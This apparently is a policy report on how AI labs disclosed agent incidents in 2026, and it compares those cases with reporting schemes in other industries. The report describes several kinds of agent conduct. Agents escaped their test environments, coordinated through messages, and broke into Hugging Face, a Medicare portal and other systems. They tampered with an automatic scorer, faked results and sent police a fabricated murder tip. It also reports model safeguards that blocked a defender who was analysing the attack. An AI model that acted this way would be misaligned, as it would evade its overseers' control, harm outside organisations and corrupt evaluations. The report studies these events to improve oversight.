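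A forthcoming rule for critical infrastructure is more precise. It will require companies to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Even then, a lab whose model helped someone attack a large hospital company might not know whether it had to report the attack, though the hospital company would know its own deadline.

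But Congress passed the law behind that rule in 2022, so companies will have waited almost five years for the details. The Force made its demand within days of its creation. For a new kind of incident, a quick and imprecise request can be useful while officials write a better rule, as long as they don't punish labs for honest disagreements about what the request means.

A lab accused of reporting late also has no clear way to defend itself. The Force hasn't set out who would judge the delay or where the lab could appeal. The June order explicitly gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court, so a lab couldn't use it to demand a timely decision on whether its model is covered.

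A future president could disband the Force or revoke the June order, as Trump revoked Biden's order. Congress would have to vote to repeal a reporting statute, but a statute can also expire. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to lapse in December 2026, just as the Force was asking companies to share more.

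## Who was told, and when, after the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) got into the systems of organisations unconnected to the tests the agents were taking. Labs usually took months to find out. Their responses varied, even within one company. OpenAI warned one victim within a day of finding an incident and another after about a month.

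The table covers six cases involving agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Dates are in 2026 unless it gives another year.

| Incident | When it happened | Lab found it | Lab told those affected | A government heard | The public heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
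| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | Late September |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations | From April | About 23 July | By September | Unclear | 30 July |
| An Anthropic model broke into other outside systems | January | August | By September | Unclear | September |
| Anthropic models filed 20 US visa applications | Disputed | Late September | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October |
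| An Anthropic model sent police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |

Accounts conflict on the dates of the 20 visa applications. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), a State Department official dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026. The 23 July date for the three organisations is also uncertain. It comes from a letter, published by US Rep. Casar's office, in which he asks whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before that day.

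| Incident | Before the lab found it | From finding it to telling those affected | Total | Who brought it to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 9 days | The victim |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days | OpenAI |
| Three organisations | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Unclear, but 7 days to publication | 13 to 17 weeks to publication | Anthropic |
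| Other outside systems | About 7 months | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic |
| Visa applications | About 1 to 14 months | 1 to 3 weeks | About 1 to 14 months | Anthropic |
| False tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days | Anthropic |

### Hugging Face found out first

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability left their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and described it publicly on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also reported the attack to law enforcement, but didn't know which model the attacker had used.

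OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to unexpected behaviour by its agents, and a day later they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins after the attack. The two companies made the connection quickly because Hugging Face knew what it had lost. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July and later said it was notifying the owners of other services whose accounts the agents had used.

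OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The company's own technical report supplies the dates:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test could continue.
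- **5 July:** A second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of software inside OpenAI's research network.
- **6 July:** OpenAI told JFrog, the software's maker, about the flaw.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

JFrog heard about the flaw within a day. The more alarming news, that agents were working together to escape, didn't reach the right people even inside OpenAI. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. If an internal rule had required staff to report any escape attempt to someone with authority to stop the test, that person would have had two weeks to act between the June alert and the attack.

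Safeguards on commercial AI models also slowed down the victim, Hugging Face. When the company tried to use the models to analyse the attack, the safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. OpenAI later admitted the company to its programme for trusted cyber users, but a defender needs that access before an attack.

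Legal requirements played a small part in these disclosures. State officials said the breach didn't meet California's reporting threshold. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities. OpenAI may not have had to, since the EU's rules mainly cover models on the market and an unreleased model did most of the hacking. CNA explains that state breach-notification laws would have applied only if the agents had exposed certain kinds of personal information.

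### What METR and Redwood could see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine how its agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the terms of the inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

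Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the agents broke in to get the answers to their test. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. This affects the fix, because hiding the answers better wouldn't stop an agent from tampering with the scoring.

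The inquiry had narrow limits. OpenAI restricted it to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood, lists what the agreement excluded:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach went
- whether OpenAI investigated the incident properly
- whether its planned repairs would be effective

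The inquiry also didn't cover the agents' activity during training in May or their later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. It therefore couldn't settle whether OpenAI should have stopped the test in June or warned anyone sooner. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's technical report before both reports came out on 26 August, and didn't check its claims.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed the investigators to publish only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, though their private report had more than 100. They said that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

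*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* has some claim to be called independent, although a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that nobody should use that word for such a report, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse access next time. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They published the limits on their work and contradicted OpenAI on the agents' motive. When they complained that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more.

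But the critic is right about the pressure. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected decisions during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator appointed by a regulator could have written a harsh report without losing access to the next case, and could have asked about the June alert.

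### An email to a public inbox

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered the break-in while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI didn't contact Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September.

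Documents that the Australian government gave to parliament show that at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Staff saw the email about 35 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They began to verify it on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

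OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. But the company had known about a working attack on a government website for at least 29 days, while the owner had no chance to fix the flaw.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He apologised and said it had learned it was better to warn people even with only partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

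No rule specifically for AI incidents seems to have required that email, and Australia was still considering mandatory reporting in October. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a rule. The government was also examining whether the break-in had broken Australian law.

### What Anthropic found in its old records

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. The tests should have had no internet access, but someone had configured them incorrectly. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, apparently a week after finding them.

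The search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate the other three. Preparing for an outside investigation made Anthropic's own search more complete before METR had read any of those transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported no other cases as serious. It has notified everyone affected.

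METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one with OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also allows employees to share confidential information. These terms give METR a better chance of finding out whether someone missed a warning. Rep. Casar wanted to know this too, and first asked on 10 August whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had seen unusual network traffic. His follow-up letter says Anthropic's reply didn't address the question.

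The break-ins probably fell below California's reporting threshold, because Anthropic described no deaths or injuries and nothing close to the law's minimum for financial damage. A breach-notification law may have applied in one case, where a model downloaded a company's user data in bulk. But if the company didn't know about the break-in, it couldn't warn its users until Anthropic told it.

Anthropic found the visa applications and the false tip when it widened its search to less serious behaviour. In one test, a model that couldn't open a practice government form found the real one and submitted it. Another model invented a witness account of a murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police, whose spam filter caught it. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, Anthropic's public report didn't name the outside organisations because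 some of them had asked it not to. The State Department and the police identified themselves.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the police called the 81-day delay between the tip and Anthropic's warning "unacceptable". Anthropic discovered the tip after 72 days and contacted the police nine days later. It also briefed the White House and notified the other agencies involved, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police*. No law seems to have required Anthropic to report either the tip or the visa applications.

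### Slow to notice or slow to tell?

A reporting deadline usually starts when a lab discovers an incident, so it doesn't shorten the time before discovery. The table shows how long those affected would have waited for a warning under two improvements. In the first, labs must warn them within 72 hours of discovery. In the second, labs discover every incident on the day it begins but then take as long to warn them as they actually did.

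| Incident | Actual delay | With a 72-hour rule | With same-day detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 9 days | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 83 days | 57 days | 29 days |
| False tip | 81 days | 75 days | 9 days |

Faster detection would have helped more than the 72-hour rule in all three cases. The rule would have made a real difference only to Services Australia, which would have heard about the incident 26 days sooner.

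By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour by its agents. A law that punished late reports without requiring labs to search would give them another reason, besides the cost, not to do so.

The two kinds of delay are also connected, because one company's disclosure can prompt others to search for incidents of their own. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic seems to have found its first three incidents two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for that attack, which is probably not a coincidence.

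A lab may reasonably worry that an early report will be wrong, as Anthropic's was. On 30 July it said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the targets were real. It blamed the mistake partly on its wish to disclose quickly.

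That is a good reason to split the report in two. The affected organisation needs to know immediately which system the agent entered, when and how, and the lab can explain the agent's behaviour later. Anthropic's first explanation was wrong, but waiting for the correct one would have left the three organisations uninformed for longer. OpenAI waited for more facts before it contacted Services Australia, although the agency could have started working on the flaw without those facts.

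### What other enforcers might have changed

What follows is inference, because nobody can rerun the incidents under different rules.

A coalition could have spread the news that agents were escaping from tests. If OpenAI had warned the other members of the Frontier Model Forum on 6 July, when it told JFrog about the flaw, Anthropic might have started checking its own tests about two weeks earlier. But Hugging Face isn't a member, so the warning wouldn't have reached it unless someone had guessed it was in danger.

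An evaluator inside OpenAI who could see security alerts might have objected to restarting the tests on 7 July. A law that covered near misses would have applied even without an evaluator. With a 72-hour deadline, a report on the June alert would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the attack. But the staff on call thought the test could safely continue, so they might not have recognised the alert as a near miss. They would have had more reason to report the second alert, but that report would have been due only three days before the attack, leaving a regulator little time to read it and intervene.

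In the Medicare portal case, the Forum would have been little help to Services Australia, which isn't an AI lab. A clearinghouse with the right contacts could have phoned the agency's security team and alerted the rest of the government on the same day. That would have saved most of the nine days after the email, but the clearinghouse could have acted only once OpenAI had decided to report.

California's law wouldn't have solved this problem even if it had covered the break-in, because the report would have gone to a state office, and the law doesn't list foreign governments among those the office may share it with. A better rule would require the lab to tell its own regulator and to warn the owner of the affected system directly, even if the system is abroad.

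An outside overseer has already helped in the case of Anthropic's break-ins, since Anthropic found the January incident while preparing records for METR. If embedded evaluators had routinely asked for such records from the start of the year, Anthropic might have noticed its misconfigured tests before running them on more models. A law that only required reporting would have done little between January and July, because Anthropic didn't know it had anything to report. A law that also required labs to check whether their tests were offline could have helped.

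**The visa applications and the false tip.** A 72-hour rule would have required Anthropic to warn the police by 1 October, six days earlier than it did. The federal task force demanded immediate disclosure only on 9 October, after Anthropic had already contacted the police and the State Department. A coalition would have had little reason to pass on news of a tip that a spam filter had caught, although other labs could have used the news to check whether their own agents were submitting real forms.

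### The cases that became known

Six cases are too few to show which enforcer works best, and they aren't a random sample. The labs found five of them by searching old records. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, is the only victim in the table known to have identified an intrusion before the lab did, and a small charity or local council might not notice one at all.

Outsiders have found other cases. The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. After an outside tester reported unsanctioned actions by AI models, Anthropic said it was working with the tester to learn more (CNN, 2026). In such cases the lab depends on the tester for information. The research group Transluce detected a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents apparently linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic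 отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

The known total is already much larger than six. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and study their training data. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

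Those numbers can't show which lab has the safest agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have searched very large sets of records and published some of what they found. A lab that hasn't searched its records could have had just as many incidents without knowing about them, and so have none to disclose.

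## What happened in other industries that had to report safety failures?

Some other industries have run reporting schemes for decades, and researchers have measured the results of several. Researchers can learn little from the number of reports alone, because it leaves out failures that nobody reported. The most useful studies compare what companies promised or reported with a second record, such as factory emissions or patients' files.

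| Scheme | Enforcer | Who reports | Who receives the reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care | A coalition without penalties | Chemical companies | Their trade association |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | A coalition with a regulator behind it | Nuclear plant operators | Inspectors from the industry |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | A third party | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff | NASA |
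| Breach-notification laws | The law | Companies that lose personal data | The people affected |
| Reports of side effects from medicines | The law for manufacturers, but often nobody for doctors | Manufacturers and doctors | A medicines regulator |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Nobody, because sharing is voluntary | Companies and agencies | The US government and one another |

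### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

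Under the programme's disclosure rule, members promised to report chemical hazards promptly to officials, employees, customers and the public. They also accepted six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets. Once a year, each company graded its own progress and sent the result, signed by the chief executive, to the association. Nobody outside the company had to check the grade. The association had little power over its members, partly because antitrust law often restricts how competitors can punish one another. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but hadn't done so.

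King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of emissions that US law requires factories to report, for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous each is, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A company scored badly if its plants emitted more than that.

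Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a respectable label. Membership didn't seem to change their behaviour. After allowing for size and other differences, non-members increased their yearly rate of emission cuts by about 11 percentage points between the late 1980s and the period after 1990, while members increased theirs by only about 2 points. King and Lenox suggest that outside pressure may have shifted to the companies that hadn't joined.

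In a simpler comparison of the years from 1990 onward, members also improved more slowly than similar non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox accounted for lasting differences between companies. They found no sign that membership helped, but it would be less safe to conclude that it did harm.

The study has other limits. Its models account for only a small part of the difference in how much companies improved. Members may have measured their emissions more carefully than nonmembers did, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox didn't measure accidents or how quickly members warned the public, so the study is better evidence about whether companies keep unenforced promises than about whether they report candidly.

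The industry replied that it had since replaced the programme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (The Duke Chronicle, 2002). Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports one study author's view that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance. They also need a forum for changing the rules.

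The Frontier Model Forum's agreement resembles the early version of Responsible Care, since the Forum has announced no penalties or outside checks. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half during the study, so members' emissions alone might have made the programme look successful. The law required non-members to publish the same figures, which allowed researchers to see otherwise. No comparable record exists of AI labs' dangerous findings, so outsiders couldn't repeat this study on the Forum.

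### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. It then grades the plant and shares the grade with the industry's chief executives. Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the companies' shared fear that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

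Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point to differences from Responsible Care that could explain why. Fewer companies took part in INPO, and government regulation limited the competition between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also act as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then inspected the plant itself, and in one case ordered it to shut down.

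The plants' mutual insurer applies milder pressure. It considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad rating costs a plant money long before the regulator gets involved.

In the earlier numerical example, the lab reported only when it faced both audits and fines. INPO works in a similar way, because the industry supplies knowledgeable inspectors and the regulator supplies the serious penalty. It probably helps that INPO has rarely gone to the regulator, because plant staff would show the inspectors less if they expected every problem to be passed on.

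The evidence is weaker than for Responsible Care, because Rees had no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. Regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, which could explain part of the improvement. INPO's plant reports are confidential, so people who live near a plant have to trust that someone is acting on the findings.

### Why pilots report to NASA

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew reported the mistake under United's internal disclosure rule, and the airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. Six weeks later TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

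The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of it because the agency that would read about their mistakes could also suspend their licences. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as saying that its enforcement role would have discouraged trust in the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run it. NASA began operating the Aviation Safety Reporting System on 15 April 1976, and the FAA paid for it.

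A report goes through four steps:

1. A pilot describes what happened and gives a name and contact details on a separate strip of the form.
2. NASA's analysts, who know aviation well, read the report and may call the pilot with questions.
3. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it to the pilot as proof of reporting. It keeps no copy of the name.
4. NASA removes other identifying details and adds the account to a public database. It can also alert the FAA, airlines or manufacturers to a hazard.

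The pilot gets two kinds of protection. Under a federal regulation, the FAA can't use the report in an enforcement case unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA also promises not to fine or suspend the pilot if it learns about the same mistake another way, such as from radar or another witness. This promise applies only if the mistake was unintentional, the pilot reported it within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it, and the pilot had no violation in an FAA case in the previous five years. It excludes accidents, crimes and cases that show the pilot isn't competent to fly.

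The table shows how this works for a pilot with a clean record.

| Event | What the FAA can do |
| --- | --- |
| The pilot leaves the assigned altitude by mistake and reports it within a week | Record a violation, but not impose a fine or suspension |
| The pilot makes the same mistake but waits three weeks to report it | Penalise the pilot, using evidence other than the report |
| The pilot breaks the rule deliberately | Penalise the pilot, using evidence other than the report |
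| The aircraft crashes | Use the report as well as other evidence |

The promise of immunity has value only if pilots think they might get caught. Suppose a pilot sees a 20% chance that the FAA will notice an altitude mistake and impose a suspension that costs $10,000 in pay. Filing a report is then worth $2,000 on average. If the FAA never noticed such mistakes, the immunity would be worth nothing. A safe harbour for AI labs would likewise have value only if the labs thought they might get caught.

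The system received about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA. The average was 11,000 a month in 2025 (AIN, 2025), and the total now exceeds 2.3 million (NASA's *CALLBACK*). NASA runs a similar system for railway workers, which suggests that the approach can work outside aviation.

NASA called the 2023 rise in reports a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That is reasonable, but more reports could also mean more flights or more mistakes. A fall is just as hard to interpret. When reports to a separate aviation programme declined in 2025, its organisers suggested that the cause might be improved safety, the season or lower staff participation, according to AIN.

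According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, NASA doesn't verify the reports. Nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported, so the database can show that an instruction confuses pilots, but not how often. The system has clearly made people willing to report, but its effect on crashes is harder to separate from the effects of better aircraft, training and air traffic control.

### What the law achieved with stolen data

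California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003, and most other states passed similar ones over the next few years. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare those that had a law with those that didn't yet have one.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that laws requiring organizations to disclose data breaches reduced identity theft by about 6% on average. The estimate was based on complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009.

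The laws can work by prompting people who receive a notice to cancel a card or watch for fraud, and by leading companies to spend more on security to avoid the embarrassment of sending notices. But a notice can't help when a thief got the data from a stolen wallet, or when the recipient throws the letter away. Complaints are also an imperfect measure. If notices made victims more likely to complain, the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

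A 6% reduction is modest, but better than what King and Lenox found for Responsible Care. It's an average over all companies covered by the laws, including those that ignored them, so stricter enforcement might have achieved more. Unlike California's AI law, breach laws also require companies to send the warning directly to the people who can use it.

### Why most side effects go unreported

Regulators approve a medicine after tests on a limited number of patients, so they rely on later reports to discover rare side effects. Manufacturers must by law pass these reports on. In the United States, a company must report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning of it. American doctors, who usually see the patient first, report voluntarily. Some countries, including France, also require doctors to report.

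In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the number of reports with the number of reactions that a more thorough method, such as a search of medical records, would find. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. For particular serious reactions to particular medicines, the median was 85%.

At an under-reporting rate of 94%, only 6 of every 100 reactions are reported, so the true number is about 17 times the reported one. But in the middle half of the studies, under-reporting ranged from 82% to 98%, which implies a true number between about 6 and 50 times the reported one. So a regulator can't just multiply the reports by 17 to find out how dangerous a medicine is.

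Requiring manufacturers to report harms does little to close this gap. Suppose a medicine harms 1,000 patients and doctors report 60 of the cases, all to the manufacturer. Even if the manufacturer passes on every report it receives, the other 940 cases stay hidden, and larger fines for late reports wouldn't reveal them.

An AI lab that runs its model itself is in a better position than a drug company because it can search its own records, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. A law requiring such searches could therefore work better for labs than for drug companies. But a lab depends on users to tell it about harm if it publishes a model's weights, or if a customer uses the model inside a hospital and keeps the records there. The 94% figure is a useful warning for those cases, even though doctors and software users have different reasons for not reporting harm.

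### When the government protects companies that share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 left companies to decide whether to share information about cyber threats. Congress passed it to make sharing less risky, after discussing with companies what protection they needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. Companies typically share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a computer that criminals use. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) and Mondaq describe the law's protections against four risks.

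| What a company may fear | What the Act provides |
| --- | --- |
| Someone sues it for sharing the information | Protection from liability |
| Sharing with a competitor breaks antitrust law | An antitrust exemption |
| A journalist obtains the report through a public-records request | An exemption from disclosure |
| A regulator uses the report against the company | Limits on regulatory use |

In 2016 the cybersecurity agency CISA created Automated Indicator Sharing, which lets computers exchange signs of cyber threats in real time (SANS Institute). Participation rose in 2019 and 2020, but the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information (DHS OIG, 2022).

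The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of threat indicators they shared fell by 93%, according to The Record's account of a 2024 inspector general's report. Sharing fell mainly because an unnamed federal agency stopped taking part over security concerns about transferring its data. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supplied information.

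The Act's legal protections were fully in force during those years. They reduced the burden of sharing (c in the earlier condition), but companies also needed a benefit (b), and poor-quality warnings offered little. But companies also exchange warnings outside Automated Indicator Sharing, through industry groups. A joint review by several inspectors general found sharing under the Act adequate overall but hampered by barriers, according to Mondaq.

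The Act expired on 30 September 2025. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) recounts that companies went without its protection for six weeks that autumn and again for a few days around the start of February 2026. The lapses were a rough test of how much the protections matter. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Computer Weekly also reports that the 2025 lapse apparently had a limited effect.

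The lapses were a weak test of whether companies would keep sharing without legal cover, because they were short and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the protections. Congress did so in February and backdated them to the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that already trusted one another may keep sharing through a six-week lapse, but they might stop if the protections were gone for years.

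The Act is now in force only until 11 December 2026, under a stopgap that President Trump signed on 2 September. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants any such renewal to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. A defence bill that the House has passed would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Supporters of renewal include banks and utilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

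Daniel thinks the Act's existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would update them to mention threats such as distillation, which is using a model's answers to copy it. A similar law for AI labs should probably avoid an expiry date that could let it lapse because of an unrelated dispute.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

The Frontier Model Forum cites aviation and nuclear energy as industries with useful lessons for sharing information about AI. The nuclear comparison clearly fits in one respect, because there are only a few frontier developers. A small team of inspectors could visit all of them regularly, and the chief executives would know whose lab had the worst grade. But the labs compete fiercely for the same customers, while regulation limited competition between the nuclear companies that founded INPO, so a lab's peers may be less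 willing to help it improve.

NASA's approach is harder to copy in an industry with few companies. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but removing a lab's name from a report may do little to hide the lab. Suppose a clearinghouse publishes an anonymous report that an unreleased model wrote a working attack on hospital software. If only two labs have a model that capable, readers have at least an even chance of guessing the right one. If only six people knew about the attack, the lab's managers could identify the employee who reported it more easily than the public could. The clearinghouse could better protect that employee by keeping the report private until several similar ones had arrived, though it would still have to warn the hospitals at once.

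AI systems also change faster than aircraft or power stations. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson about a confusing instrument stays useful for years. A lab may replace its model within months, and a report about how the old one behaved could be out of date before an analyst finishes with it. That matters less for mistakes in how people run the models, such as Anthropic's misconfigured tests, because other labs could make those mistakes with any model. Reports like those pilots send to NASA would describe such mistakes well.

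Explaining the model's own behaviour is harder. An aviation analyst can file a report under a familiar heading, such as a departure from the assigned altitude. The Forum says the categories for frontier AI risks are still developing, and warns that companies will interpret vague definitions differently, which makes their reports hard to compare. Many experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained independently that definitions of dangerous abilities are too vague. Vague definitions can lead labs to report nothing, for fear that the legal protection won't apply, or to report too much. O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline, a US service for reporting child sexual abuse material, as an example of excessive reporting.

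Labs have also misunderstood their own incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their first explanations. NASA's analysts rely mainly on a pilot's explanation of what went wrong, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be false. An AI reporting scheme would therefore need the original logs as well as the written report, so that researchers could study an incident again once they understood such failures better.

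Those logs could be dangerous to share. NASA can publish an account of a pilot who misheard an instruction because almost nobody could use it to crash an aircraft, but the log of the hospital test contains a working attack. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement limits recipients to using shared information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as testing models and improving safeguards. Such a limit is hard to enforce, because a company that has learned how a rival's model found a flaw can't easily prove that it used that knowledge only to build a better test.

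The best precedent for dangerous reports may be automated sharing under the 2015 Act, most of which stopped after a federal agency withdrew. The agency had legal permission to share and an existing system for doing so, but it didn't trust the transfer of its data. A lab deciding whether to send a log that contains attack code would have at least as much reason to worry.

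## Who has decided what dangerous research stays unpublished?

The reporting rules for pilots, doctors and manufacturers mostly require disclosure. Rules that restrict publication have a separate history in nuclear physics, cryptography and biology. Individual scientists, committees, a non-profit and governments have at different times decided what stayed unpublished.

One person who shares restricted information can defeat the restriction for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse. When a rule instead requires disclosure, one person speaking up helps, because a single warning may be enough.

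### One refusal in 1939

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, learned that scientists in Europe had split the uranium nucleus. He feared that each split nucleus might release neutrons that would split others, a chain reaction that could power a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a laboratory in Paris, and suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart uses the physicists' papers and later interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

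In March the Paris team and physicists at Columbia University independently found that fission releases neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, thought secrecy violated scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. Then the Paris team published its own result. Szilard argued that one important secret remained, the number of neutrons each fission releases.

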